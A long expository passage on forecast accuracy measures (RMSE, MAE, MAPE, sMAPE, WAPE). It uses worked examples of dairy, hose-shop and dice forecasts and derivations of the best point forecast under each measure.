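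Willmott and his colleagues had written that measures based on sums of squares break the triangle inequality, the rule that going from one point to another by way of a third can't be shorter than going directly. Chai and Draxler (2014) replied in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, showing among other things that RMSE obeys the rule. The two sides could disagree because MSE breaks it and RMSE doesn't. For example, if three one-month series have the values 0, 1 and 2, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, which is more than the 1 + 1 of the two steps. The corresponding RMSEs are 2, 1 and 1, which satisfy the rule. This removes an objection to RMSE but gives no reason to prefer it to MAE, which also obeys the rule.

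Their other argument is that RMSE represents a model's performance better when the errors are normal. If the bias is also zero, RMSE estimates $\sigma$, and about 68% of errors will be smaller in size than the RMSE. But multiplying the MAE by 1.25 gives an estimate of the same $\sigma$, although MAE needs about 14% more months of data to be equally precise. Brassington calls MAE the more robust choice partly because it varies less from sample to sample, but it varies less only because it is the smaller number. After multiplication by 1.25, it varies slightly more than RMSE.

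Which measure needs fewer months of data depends on the shape of the error distribution. For Laplace errors, RMSE needs about 25% more months than MAE. *Root mean square error or mean absolute error?* (2022) similarly recommends RMSE when the errors have fewer extremes than a normal distribution, MAE when they have more, and either when they are about normal. It also warns that RMSE and MAE alone can mislead when two forecasts have errors of different shapes, and recommends looking at the ratio of the two measures as well.

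Chai and Draxler did not claim that RMSE is superior. They recommended using several measures, including both of these.

Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, calls the choice a false dichotomy and derives each measure from an assumption about how the errors are distributed. The derivation uses the likelihood, which is the probability that a model gives to the data that actually occurred. Under a normal distribution, the probability of an error $e$ is proportional to $\exp(-e^2/2\sigma^2)$. Multiplying these terms over a whole test period adds their exponents, so the likelihood depends on the errors only through $\sum e_i^2$, and the forecast with the smallest RMSE has the highest likelihood. A Laplace distribution has $|e|$ in place of $e^2$, so the forecast with the smallest MAE has the highest likelihood.

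The normal and Laplace assumptions differ most for large errors. With a standard deviation of 10, an error of 40 is about 1/3,000 as probable as an error of zero under the normal distribution, and about 1/290 as probable under the Laplace. A large error is therefore much stronger evidence against a forecast if its errors are assumed to be normal.

Hodson's argument also gives the RMSE-to-MAE ratio a more exact use. If both distributions are centred on zero and have the spread that best fits the errors, the normal has the higher likelihood when the ratio is below about 1.32, and the Laplace when it is above. The fixed-growth forecast's ratio of 1.27 favours the normal, but only very weakly, because its twelve monthly errors are only about 1.6 times as likely under the normal as under the Laplace. When the evidence is this weak, Hodson suggests reporting both measures with weights, or a weighted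 average. Where the evidence clearly favours one distribution, he thinks reporting both is unnecessary and may confuse readers.

Hodson's derivation assumes that the errors are independent and all come from the same distribution, and he says that for many interesting problems neither holds. Twelve monthly forecasts from one origin are a clear example, because errors tend to grow with the horizon and a forecast that is too low in May will often be too low in June. The derivation also concerns which forecast the data support and leaves out the consequences of errors. A shop that loses customers when it runs out of hoses may care about large misses whatever distribution they come from.

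Robeson and Willmott (2023), who support MAE, accept in *Decomposition of the mean absolute error (MAE) into systematic and unsystematic components* that scientists kept using MSE partly because it splits neatly into components. To give MAE a similar advantage, they divide each absolute error among bias, a slope component and scatter, in proportion to the size of each. On a reconstruction of the Colorado River's flow, the slope component made up 34% of the MAE, because the model underestimated flow in high-flow years.

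Robeson and Willmott's components add up to the MAE, but the division is a convention and less natural than the one for MSE. Under their formulas, bias accounts for about 72% of the seasonal naive forecast's MAE in 1960. Yet that forecast was too low in every month, so its bias equals its MAE in size. Robeson and Willmott acknowledge that their method shrinks the bias component and advise reporting the ordinary bias as well.

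### Outliers that should count and outliers that shouldn't

Experience has long favoured absolute errors when the data contain a few extreme values. Hodson recounts that Ronald Fisher showed in 1920 that squared errors are the best choice for normally distributed errors, but let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute errors often work better in practice. Even if only one error in 500 comes from a normal distribution with three times the spread of the others, MAE measures the overall spread more precisely than RMSE.

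Suppose a strike cut the dairy's September sales to 20 thousand litres, when they would otherwise have been 88 thousand. Method X had forecast 92 thousand and method Y 82 thousand. In each of the other eleven months, X was off by 4 thousand litres and Y by 6 thousand.

| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Miss in the strike month | 72 | 62 |
| MAE, all twelve months | **9.67** | 10.67 |
| RMSE, all twelve months | 21.1 | **18.8** |
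| RMSE without the strike month | **4.0** | 6.0 |

X was the better method in every ordinary month and would have been closer in September too without the strike. Y has the lower RMSE only because its September forecast happened to be too low for a normal month. X has the lower MAE, although the strike halves its lead from 2 thousand litres to 1 thousand. Y would have had the lower MAE as well if its September forecast had been low enough, so MAE reduces the influence of an unusual month but doesn't remove it.

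For the garden-hose shop, by contrast, RMSE gives the more useful ranking because it puts forecast B last. B has the lowest MAE despite missing the July peak by 60 hoses. Forecast A missed it by only 10, so the peak could be forecast. The shop could probably cover a shortage of 4 hoses from a small reserve, but a shortage of 60 would leave customers without hoses in the month when most of them want one. MAE counts B's July miss the same as fifteen misses of 4, which understates the damage.

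An even more robust measure makes this problem worse. Hodson discusses measures based on the median, which a few extreme values barely affect. The strike does not change the median absolute error, which is 4 for method X and 6 for method Y. But the median absolute error is also 4 for forecast B, against 10 for forecast A, and it would stay at 4 even if B had missed July by 600 hoses.

A strike and a missed peak both appear in the calculation as one large error, so the forecaster has to find out which one happened. *Error measures* advises users of MSE always to check the forecasts and actual values for large errors. It suggests leaving out errors that don't matter for the decision, or using absolute errors instead. A reasonable test for keeping such months is whether they will come again and whether the method could have anticipated them. The dairy's strike fails on both counts if it was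 a single dispute, while a July peak comes every year.

The strike can count differently a year later, when the seasonal naive forecast for September would be 20 thousand litres because it copies the strike along with the season. By then a forecaster can correct for the strike, so the resulting error is a fault of the method and belongs in the score.

RMSE's emphasis on large errors matters more when one RMSE pools the errors from many series. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) gives the example of a forecasting competition in which five of 1,001 series dominated the RMSE rankings.

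Leaving months out also lets the forecaster pick the winner, perhaps unintentionally, as dropping March 1960 would in the airline comparison. It is safer to decide which events justify an exclusion before scoring anything, drop the affected months for every method, and report the scores with and without them.

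## What does dividing by the actual value do to MAPE?

An error of 10 garden hoses counts the same in January as in July under both RMSE and MAE. Under MAPE it counts ten times as much in January, because the shop sells 20 hoses then and 200 in July. *Error measures* brings this out by rewriting MAPE as a weighted sum of absolute errors:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{1}{y_{T+h}}\,|e_{T+h}|.$$

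MAE weights every month equally, while MAPE weights each month by one over its actual value. The hose shop's weights, rescaled to add up to 100%, are as follows.

| Months | Sales per month | Share of the year's sales, per month | Share of MAPE's weight, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, February, December | 20 | 1.8% | 19.4% |
| March, November | 40 | 3.6% | 9.7% |
| April, October | 80 | 7.3% | 4.8% |
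| May, September | 120 | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| June, August | 180 | 16.4% | 2.2% |
| July | 200 | 18.2% | 1.9% |

Cutting the January error by one hose lowers the year's MAPE by 0.42 percentage points, while the same cut in July lowers it by only 0.04. A forecaster trying to lower MAPE would therefore focus on winter, when the shop has least to gain. The shop sells an average of 92 hoses a month, but forecast A's MAPE of 21.5% is the same as an error of 10 hoses would give if the shop sold 47 every month.

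Small actual values have the same influence when a forecaster averages percentage errors over several products. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE) Has Served Its Duty*, a post by the forecasting software supplier Blue Yonder, gives the example of a shop that forecast 91.8 bottles of water and sold 108, and forecast 1.9 cans of tuna and sold one. The water forecast was off by 16 bottles, or 15%, and the tuna forecast by 0.9 cans, or 90%. If customers arrive independently and the shop sells 1.9 cans on average, it will sell exactly one about 28% of the time, so even a perfect forecast of the average would often be off by 90%. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) found the same pattern in bicycle hire in Seoul, where an error of about 14 bicycles matters little at busy times but quiet periods dominate MAPE.

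A rising MAPE need not mean worse forecasting. Paul Goodwin, in *Foresight* (2025), discusses a 2006 survey in which companies' average MAPE appeared to have risen from about 15% to 24% over two decades. He treats the figures cautiously, partly because only 86 of 480 companies replied and because firms had multiplied their product lines, which may have lowered the sales of each one. Lower sales alone can raise MAPE considerably. If customers buy independently, a perfect forecast of average sales has a MAPE of about 8% for a product that sells an average of 100 a month. If the product is split into four varieties that each sell an average of 25, the MAPE for each is about 17%.

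### Zeros, negative values and temperatures

MAPE is undefined if any actual value in the test period is zero. If the shop sold no hoses in January, a forecast of 2 would give an error of 2 divided by 0, and even a correct forecast of 0 would give 0 divided by 0. MAPE therefore can't be used for most intermittent series, which have many zero periods, such as monthly sales of a spare part. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated intermittent series for their comparison of TimesFM-3 with classical methods, but could not calculate MAPE for any of them because every series contained a zero. They note that these were also the series on which the error measures disagreed most.

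MAPE still works with negative actual values if one ignores their minus sign. But a series that takes both signs will usually have some values close to zero, and the percentage errors at those values dominate the average. Suppose a shop makes monthly profits of £10,000 and £100, then a loss of £5,000, and the forecast is £1,000 out each time. The percentage errors are 10%, 1,000% and 20%, so the MAPE is 343%. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* illustrates the problem with monthly returns on Walt Disney shares, which include both negative values and exact zeros.

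MAPE also makes sense only when zero means none of the quantity being measured. Zero litres of ice cream means no ice cream, but zero degrees Celsius is just the freezing point of water, so the choice of temperature scale can change which forecast has the lower MAPE. Suppose the average temperature is 2°C in January and 20°C in July. Forecast P misses January by 1°C and July by 3°C. Forecast Q misses January by 2°C and gets July exactly right.

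| Scale | MAPE of P | MAPE of Q |
|---|---|---|
| Celsius | **32.5%** | 50.0% |
| Fahrenheit | 6.5% | **5.1%** |

Converting litres to millilitres multiplies the error and the actual value by the same number, so MAPE stays the same. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit also adds 32 to the actual value but nothing to the error, so every percentage shrinks, and January's shrinks most. Q has the lower MAE on both scales (1°C against 2°C for P).

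### What software does with zeros

Many commercial forecasting packages report a MAPE for series with zeros anyway. According to *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013), they leave out the zero periods and average the rest, which hides part of the error.

Suppose the hose shop now sells nothing in December, January and February, and the same as before in the other nine months. Forecast D is 10% too low in each of those nine months and predicts 1 hose for each winter month. Forecast E is 9% too low in the nine months and predicts 100 hoses for each winter month. Software that skips the months with no sales gives D a MAPE of 10% and E a MAPE of 9%, so E ranks higher. A shop that followed E would stock 300 hoses for the winter and sell none. The MAE, which includes all twelve months, is 8.9 hoses for D and 32.8 for E.

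How much leaving out the zeros matters depends on why they occur. *Mape_Maker* (2019), a program that generates scenarios for renewable power, uses MAPE because the measure is popular in that field, and its documentation lists the need to ignore zeros among MAPE's known faults. Solar panels produce nothing at night, which any sensible forecast predicts, so leaving out the nights loses little information. But a wind farm produces nothing in calm weather, which is hard to predict and matters to the grid, so leaving out calm hours removes some of the errors a user would most want to see.

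Another fix is to put a small constant in the denominator. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026), which tests software that chooses among forecasting methods, uses 0.1 because its data contain values near zero. The constant then largely determines the score. Forecast E's error of 100 hoses in January counts as 10,000% if the hose shop divides by at least 1 hose, and as 1,000% if it divides by at least 10. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, more openly reports where a measure is undefined and how many cases that affects. The impact in the title of Kolassa's 2023 commentary, *How We Deal with Zero Actuals Has a Huge Impact*, is on both the size of the MAPE and which forecast does best under it. Readers can therefore learn little from a MAPE for a series with zeros unless they also know the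 rule used for the zeros.

### In what sense MAPE is asymmetric

Whether MAPE treats forecasts that are too high the same as forecasts that are too low depends on what you hold fixed when comparing them. Forecasters have argued about this for forty years.

If the actual value is fixed, MAPE is symmetric. When actual sales are 100, forecasts of 90 and 110 both have a 10% error. Goodwin and Lawton (1999) made this point in defence of MAPE in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE*.

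Swapping the forecast and the actual value changes the score because the error is divided by a different number. In an example Spyros Makridakis gave in 1993, an actual value of 150 and a forecast of 100 give an error of 33%, while an actual value of 100 and a forecast of 150 give 50%. With the actual value held at 150, forecasts of 100 and 200 both score 33%, so the example doesn't support Makridakis's conclusion that equal errors above the actual value score worse than those below it.

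*Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* points out that if neither sales nor forecasts can be negative, the lowest possible forecast is zero, which scores 100%, while a forecast can be too high by any amount. When actual sales are 100, a forecast of 1,000 scores 900%. But MAE has the same limit, since a forecast of zero misses by 100 units and a forecast of 1,000 misses by 900. The limit comes from the data and would apply to any measure based on the size of the error.

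Unlike MAE, MAPE penalises a given forecast more for being too high than for being too low by the same amount. Suppose the forecast is 100 and sales could turn out to be either 50 or 150. The forecast misses by 50 units in both cases, but MAPE divides by actual sales, so it scores the miss as 100% if sales are 50 and 33% if they are 150. The penalty here is three times as large when the forecast is too high, which gives forecasters a reason to aim low.

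Rob Hyndman traces the confusion over MAPE's asymmetry in *Errors on Percentage Errors* (2025) and in a post of the same title on his blog Hyndsight. Scott Armstrong seems to have been the first to describe the asymmetry, writing in 1985 that MAPE "has a bias favoring estimates that are below the actual values". *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006), by Hyndman and Anne Koehler, then got the direction wrong. It said that MAPE penalises positive errors more heavily, but it defined the error as actual minus forecast, so MAPE penalises negative errors more. Hyndman thinks they had in mind the everyday idea that a forecast which is too high has a positive error. He finds the debate over symmetry not very useful, because whether symmetry matters depends on the problem.

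In one family of simulated series, Ebrahim and colleagues found that the winner changed between MAPE and MASE, which they attribute to MAPE's asymmetry. But the two measures also divide each series' errors by different quantities, so they weight the individual series differently, and this could change the winner without any asymmetry.

Patrick Bower, a supply-chain manager writing in the same 2025 volume of *Foresight* as Goodwin, denies that asymmetry affects how people forecast. He recalls that when he led a consulting team analysing demand at several businesses about 20 years earlier, all of them forecast too high, whichever accuracy measure they used, mainly because sales and marketing staff believed in their own plans. He suspects that few of these staff could say how the measures differ. Bower gives no figures, but his account is a good reason to doubt that people lower their forecasts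 to suit MAPE. It does not cover software that tries many methods and keeps the one with the lowest MAPE, which will tend to pick methods that forecast low even if nobody intends it to.

### The symmetric MAPE

Armstrong's remedy was to divide each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. Makridakis later proposed nearly the same measure under the name symmetric MAPE, or sMAPE:

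$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{|e_{T+h}|}{(y_{T+h}+\hat y_{T+h|T})/2}.$$

Swapping the forecast and the actual value no longer changes the score, so Makridakis's pair of 100 and 150 gives 40% either way. But for the same actual value, a forecast that is too high now scores differently from one that is too low by the same amount. The table shows this for actual sales of 10.

| Forecast | Absolute error | Percentage error in MAPE | Percentage error in sMAPE |
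|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 200% |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 10.5% |
| 11 | 1 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 15 | 5 | 50% | 40% |
| 20 | 10 | 100% | 66.7% |

Under sMAPE, a forecast that is too low scores worse than one that is too high by the same amount. If the actual value is 10, the gap is small for an error of 1 and large for an error of 10, where the low forecast scores three times as badly. Goodwin and Lawton's "On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE" describes this difference. sMAPE is symmetric only in ratios, so a forecast of half the actual value scores the same as a forecast of twice the actual value.

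sMAPE doesn't solve the problem of zeros either. If the actual value is zero, the error equals the forecast and the denominator is half the forecast, so the result is 200% whether the forecast was 1 or 1,000. In the hose shop's year without winter sales, forecast D was 1 hose out in each winter month and forecast E was 100 hoses out, and both score 200% in all three months. E's slightly better forecasts for the rest of the year then give it the lower sMAPE, 57.1% against 57.9% for D. If D had correctly predicted zero, its score for those months would have been 0 divided by 0, and *Phorecaster365* notes that users need an explicit rule for that case.

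sMAPE also has several definitions. Hyndman found that Armstrong's formula adds the actual value and the forecast without taking their absolute values, so a negative forecast can push the score outside the range of 0 to 200% that Armstrong gave. With an actual value of 5, a forecast of −4 scores 1,800% and a forecast of −6 scores −2,200%. A 2004 working paper by Chen and Yang takes both absolute values before adding, and Hyndman considers this the most sensible version. It keeps the score within 200%, but every forecast with the wrong sign scores exactly 200%. A version proposed by Benito Flores in 1986 is half of Armstrong's, so the same forecasts can have an sMAPE of 10% in one paper and 20% in another. The *SMAPE* documentation for permetrics, a Python library, lists four variants. The differences mattered in the M3 competition, a large comparison of forecasting methods published in 2000,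 because some methods produced negative forecasts for positive data. Hyndman could not reproduce its published scores with any of the definitions.

*Sparse-Proof sMAPE* (Smyl, 2025) proposes msMAPE, a variant of sMAPE for non-negative data and forecasts that is meant to cope with both large values and intermittent series. In *Know Your Errors!*, a commentary *Foresight* printed with that paper, Kolassa (2025) urges forecasters to simulate many situations and see how a measure behaves before relying on it. *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error* (Kolassa, 2026) argues for giving up sMAPE altogether, calling it "either unnecessary or dangerous". Besides the fixed score for zeros, Kolassa objects that sMAPE favours whole-number forecasts when the data are counts, and a forecast of zero when enough of the values are zero.

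The airline and hose examples support both adjectives. For the fixed-growth forecast of airline passengers in 1960, sMAPE is 2.86% and MAPE is 2.88%, so sMAPE adds nothing where the data are far from zero. In the hose shop's year without winter sales, sMAPE gives the lower error to the forecast that leaves 300 unsold hoses. Hyndman also sees little point in sMAPE, except for comparing new methods with the published M3 results, and he notes that the M3 forecasts are available, so anyone can score them by another measure.

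The MAAPE, another measure that handles zeros, averages the arctangent of each percentage error. The arctangent rises more and more slowly and never exceeds about 1.57, so every error gets a finite score. But the MAAPE shares sMAPE's main defect, because any error in a month with zero sales receives the maximum score whatever its size.

A simpler change is to take the median of the percentage errors instead of their average. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* recommends this for choosing among methods when many series are available. The median limits the influence of quiet months and can still be calculated when a few actual values are zero. But like the median absolute error, it ignores the size of the largest errors, and it ranks B first among the hose forecasts, at 7.5% against 10% for C and 12.5% for A.

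### WAPE

The weighted absolute percentage error, WAPE or wMAPE, divides only once. It adds up the absolute errors and divides the total by the total of the actual values:

$$\text{WAPE} = 100\,\frac{\sum_h |e_{T+h}|}{\sum_h y_{T+h}} = 100\,\frac{\text{MAE}}{\bar y},$$

where $\bar y$ is the average actual value in the test period. For a given series and test period, $\bar y$ is the same for every method. WAPE therefore always ranks the methods as MAE does.

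| Forecast | MAE | WAPE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 every month) | 10.0 | 10.9% | 21.5% |
| B (60 in July, 4 otherwise) | **8.67** | **9.5%** | 10.9% |
| C (10% every month) | 9.17 | 10.0% | **10.0%** |

WAPE is called weighted because it averages the same monthly percentage errors as MAPE, but weights each by that month's sales. Multiplying a month's percentage error by its sales gives the absolute error, so adding the results and dividing by the year's sales gives total absolute error over total sales. July gets 18.2% of the weight and January 1.8%, whereas MAPE gives each month one twelfth. Forecast C scores 10% on both measures because its percentage error is the same in every month.

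WAPE works for series that include months with no sales, as long as other months have some. In the hose shop's year without winter sales, WAPE is 10.3% for forecast D and 37.8% for forecast E, which reflects the 300 unsold hoses. Changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the size of WAPE but can't change the ranking of the forecasts. WAPE needs a total well away from zero, so it is no better than MAPE for profits or share returns.

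WAPE also depends on which months are in the test period. Forecast A is off by 10 hoses every month, and its WAPE is 5.4% for June to August and 50% for December to February. Two methods tested on different months can therefore have very different WAPEs because of the season alone. *Phorecaster365* points out a similar difficulty with combining products. If one product sells 1,000 units with an error of 100 and another sells 10 with an error of 10, their WAPEs are 10% and 100%, which average 55%. Dividing their total error by their total sales gives 10.9%.

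### Where MAPE works well

A reader can understand a MAPE without knowing the units. A MAPE of 2.9% for the fixed-growth airline forecast shows that it was close, while its MAE of 13.28 thousand passengers means little to someone who doesn't know how many people were flying. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* (2016) attributes the use of MAPE to this easy interpretation, and adds that it suits finance, where people often measure gains and losses in relative terms. WAPE is just as easy to interpret, so this advantage alone doesn't favour MAPE.

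MAPE is more suitable when errors grow with the level of the series, as those of forecast C do. If a method typically misses by 10% of the month's sales, the busy months account for most of the squared error, while all twelve months contribute about equally to MAPE. One unusual July is therefore less likely to decide the result.

MAPE can also reveal a fault that barely raises squared errors. Vanegas Arias, Lensu and Ruiz Palacios (2025), in *A Symmetric Relative-Error Loss Function for Intermittent Multiscale Signal Modelling*, simulated a signal that mostly moves between 1 and 2 but rises as high as 11 in occasional bursts. One set of estimates follows the signal throughout, with random errors proportional to its size, typically about a tenth of it. The other matches the bursts exactly but is constant the rest of the time, so it misses all the movement between 1 and 2.

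| Estimates | MSE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal, with proportional errors | 0.215 | **11.3%** |
| Exact in the bursts, constant otherwise | **0.107** | 19.9% |

MAPE suits a user who cares about the ordinary movement. But Vanegas Arias and colleagues point out that the estimates that score best on MAPE are the ones that get the peaks wrong, and for a power company the peaks may be what matters. Their own measure tries to serve both users by scoring each error twice, once relative to the signal's distance from its lower limit and once relative to its distance from its upper limit, so the user has to know both limits.

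Hewamalage and colleagues say that forecasters devised percentage measures for stock-keeping series with high volumes and no zeros, and the measures still suit such series. The ratio of the busiest month to the quietest is a quick check on how evenly MAPE will weight a test period. It is 1.6 for the airline series and 10 for the hoses. Even on a suitable series, a percentage may not match what an error costs. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* argues that losses in stock control depend on the money tied up in extra stock or lost in missed sales. The same 10% miss by Forecast C leaves the hose shop 2 hoses short in January and 20 short in July.

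## Which forecast does best under each measure?

The best single-number forecast depends on the error measure, even for a forecaster who knows the exact predictive distribution of a month's sales. Forecasting the mean minimises her expected squared error, and forecasting the median minimises her expected absolute error. To minimise her expected percentage error, she would forecast a number lower than the median, found by weighting each possible outcome by one over its value and taking the median of the weighted distribution. Kolassa (2020) made this point in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, a commentary on the M4 forecasting competition.

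### Three short derivations

Let $Y$ be next July's sales, which are still uncertain, and let $x$ be the point forecast. The expected squared error splits into variance and squared bias, as the MSE does:

$$E\big[(Y-x)^2\big] = \text{Var}(Y) + \big(E[Y]-x\big)^2.$$

The expected squared error of a forecast $x$ is the variance of sales plus the squared difference between $x$ and mean sales. The forecast has no effect on the variance, and the squared difference is zero only if $x$ equals the mean, so the mean is the best forecast under MSE and therefore under RMSE.

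For the absolute error, consider raising the forecast by one litre. The error grows by one litre if sales turn out below the forecast and shrinks by one litre if they turn out above it. If sales have a 60% chance of exceeding the forecast, the change lowers the expected error by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 litres. In general, the expected error changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,E|Y-x| = P(Y<x) - P(Y>x),$$

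and it stops falling when the two probabilities are equal, which is at the median. How far an outcome lies above the forecast makes no difference to this rate. A possible July of 300 thousand litres raises the mean more than one of 150 thousand does, but both have the same effect on the median.

The percentage error works the same way, except that a one-litre error counts as $1/y$ when actual sales are $y$. The best forecast is therefore the median you get after multiplying each outcome's probability by $1/y$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This gives low outcomes more weight, so the best forecast can't be above the ordinary median.

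Gneiting (2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls the best forecast under MAPE the median of order −1. He also proves that if a measure multiplies each error score by a weight that depends only on the actual value, the best forecast is still the same summary, such as the mean or median, but taken from the reweighted distribution. For example, the best forecast under squared percentage errors is the mean after weighting each outcome by $1/y^2$.

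### Rolling a die

Kolassa and Martin (2011) illustrate the effect with an ordinary six-sided die in *Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day (and Rolling the Dice Shows How)*. Each roll stands for one month's demand, and the forecaster must give the same forecast every time. The expected scores are as follows.

| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.03 | 2.50 | 59% |
| 2 | 2.27 | 1.83 | **52%** |
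| 3 | 1.78 | **1.50** | 61% |
| 3.5 | **1.71** | **1.50** | 71% |
| 4 | 1.78 | **1.50** | 81% |

For rolls of a fair six-sided die, RMSE is lowest when the forecast is 3.5, the average roll. MAE is lowest for any forecast from 3 to 4, because three faces are 3 or below and three are 4 or above. MAPE is lowest at 2. It divides each error by the roll, which gives the rolls 1 to 6 weights of $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \tfrac14, \tfrac15, \tfrac16$, and the best forecast is the weighted median. A roll of 1 has 41% of the total weight and a roll of 2 has 20%, so the running total passes one half at 2.

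Most of the MAPE for the forecast of 3.5 comes from rolls of 1, where its error is 250%. A forecast of 2 has an error of 100% on those rolls and at most 67% on any other. SAS's *Tumbling dice* (2011), a blog post about the article, warns that a company that judges its forecasters only by MAPE may end up chronically short of stock.

Kolassa and Martin also examined four variants of the percentage error, and none of them has its best forecast at 3.5 either. Dividing by the forecast instead of the actual value raises the best forecast to 5. The best forecast is 4 under both sMAPE and a version that divides by the larger of the forecast and the actual value. Capping every percentage error at 100% gives 3.

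### A month with skewed sales

Sales can't fall below zero but occasionally run far above their usual level, so their distribution often has a long upper tail. A common model for this is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of sales is normal. Suppose July's sales have a median of 100 thousand litres and their logarithm has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.3. About two thirds of Julys then fall between 74 and 135 thousand. With $\sigma = 0.5$ the range is 61 to 165 thousand.

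Kolassa gives the best forecasts for this distribution in an answer on the statistics forum Cross Validated. If $\mu$ is the mean of the logarithm, they are

$$\text{RMSE: } e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}, \qquad \text{MAE: } e^{\mu}, \qquad \text{MAPE: } e^{\mu-\sigma^2}.$$

The third formula follows from the reweighting rule. Write $z$ for the logarithm of sales. Its density is proportional to $\exp(-(z-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2)$, and the weight $1/y$ equals $e^{-z}$. Multiplying them and completing the square gives

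$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(z-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} - z\Big) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\big(z-(\mu-\sigma^2)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

This is again a normal density, moved down by $\sigma^2$, so the reweighted median of sales is $e^{\mu-\sigma^2}$.

The table shows what each of the three forecasts can expect to score. RMSE and MAE are in thousands of litres.

| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
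| **σ = 0.3** | | | |
| 104.6 (mean) | **32.1** | 24.9 | 26.1% |
| 100 (median) | 32.4 | **24.7** | 24.7% |
| 91.4 (reweighted median) | 34.7 | 25.7 | **23.6%** |
| **σ = 0.5** | | | |
| 113.3 (mean) | **60.4** | 44.7 | 50.5% |
| 100 (median) | 61.8 | **43.4** | 43.4% |
| 77.9 (reweighted median) | 70.0 | 47.5 | **38.3%** |

Forecasting the median instead of the mean raises RMSE by only 1% when $\sigma$ is 0.3 and by 2% when it is 0.5, although it lowers the forecast by 4% and 12%. RMSE changes little near its minimum, so two methods can have almost the same RMSE while one forecasts noticeably lower than the other. MAPE is more sensitive, and with $\sigma = 0.5$ it is 12 percentage points higher at the mean than at the forecast that minimises it. That forecast is 77.9 thousand litres, and a dairy that produced this amount would run short in 69% of Julys.

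A forecaster can exploit this without learning anything about sales. *Error measures* warns that she might cut every forecast from her software by, say, 10%. If the software forecasts the mean and $\sigma$ is 0.3, the cut lowers her expected MAPE from 26.1% to 23.7% but raises her expected RMSE from 32.1 to 33.8 thousand litres.

The shift can also distort the seasonal pattern, because some months are harder to predict than others. Suppose the hose shop's median sales are 20 in January and 200 in July, with a $\sigma$ of 0.5 in January and 0.2 in July. The best forecasts under MAPE are 15.6 and 192 hoses, so forecast sales in July are 12 times those in January. Mean sales are 22.7 and 204, a ratio of 9. Software that adjusts its seasonal pattern to lower MAPE would exaggerate the summer peak.

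### When the best forecasts coincide

In a symmetric distribution the mean and the median are equal, so RMSE and MAE have the same best forecast. If the uncertainty about July's sales is roughly normal, the choice between RMSE and MAE makes little difference to which forecast is best.

Even when the distribution is symmetric, as with the die, the best forecast under MAPE is lower than the mean and the median. How much lower depends on how wide the distribution is compared with its level. If sales are equally likely to fall anywhere between two limits $a$ and $b$, the best forecast under MAPE is $\sqrt{ab}$. For limits of 80 and 160 it is 113.1, while the mean and the median are both 120. For limits of 110 and 130 the mean and the median are still 120, and the best forecast under MAPE is 119.6, which rounds to 120.

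The airline series is one of these easy cases. The fixed-growth forecast's RMSE for 1960 was 3.5% of average monthly traffic. If a month's traffic is lognormal with $\sigma = 0.035$ and a level of 476 thousand passengers, the best forecasts under RMSE and MAPE differ by less than a thousand passengers. This helps explain why the three measures led to such similar conclusions about that series.

### The statistician, the optimist and the pessimist

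When the distribution is very skewed, a poor forecaster can beat a good one. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price that averages 1. Each day's price is the square of a normal variable with mean zero, so it is often close to zero and occasionally very large. The variance of that variable changes from day to day. Three forecasters predict the price one day ahead:

- The statistician knows how the simulation works and what the variance is that day, and forecasts the true mean.
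- The optimist always forecasts 5.
- The pessimist always forecasts 0.05.

Gneiting scored the forecasts by squared error, absolute error, absolute percentage error and relative error, which divides by the forecast instead of the actual value. The last two are shown here as multiples, so 1.00 means 100%.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
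| Statistician | **5.07** | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | **0.87** |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | **0.96** | **14,000** | 19.24 |
| Best forecast for each measure | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician wins only on squared error, the one measure of the four for which the mean is the best forecast. She loses on the others because she forecasts the mean, not because she knows less. The last row of Gneiting's table shows how she would have scored by using the same knowledge to issue the best forecast for each measure. For absolute error that is the median, which is 0.455 times the mean on any given day. Forecasting the median lowers her score from 0.97 to 0.86, well below the pessimist's 0.96.

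No positive forecast is best under percentage error here, because a smaller one always has a lower expected score. Prices arbitrarily close to zero are so common that the reweighted median doesn't exist. Gneiting used a forecast of 0.0000000001, which scored 100% every day. The huge numbers in that column also come from the near-zero prices. Monthly sales of ice cream or hoses are far less extreme, so the example shows that this problem can occur but not how often it does.

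Gneiting recommends that the person who wants the forecasts do one of two things before anybody forecasts. They can announce the error measure, so that each forecaster can work out the best number for it. Or they can name the quantity to forecast, such as the mean or the median, and score the results with a measure for which that quantity is the best forecast. Gneiting calls such a measure consistent for the quantity. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. The second option doesn't work for every quantity, because he proves that no consistent measure exists for conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure of financial risk that gives the average loss in the worst cases.

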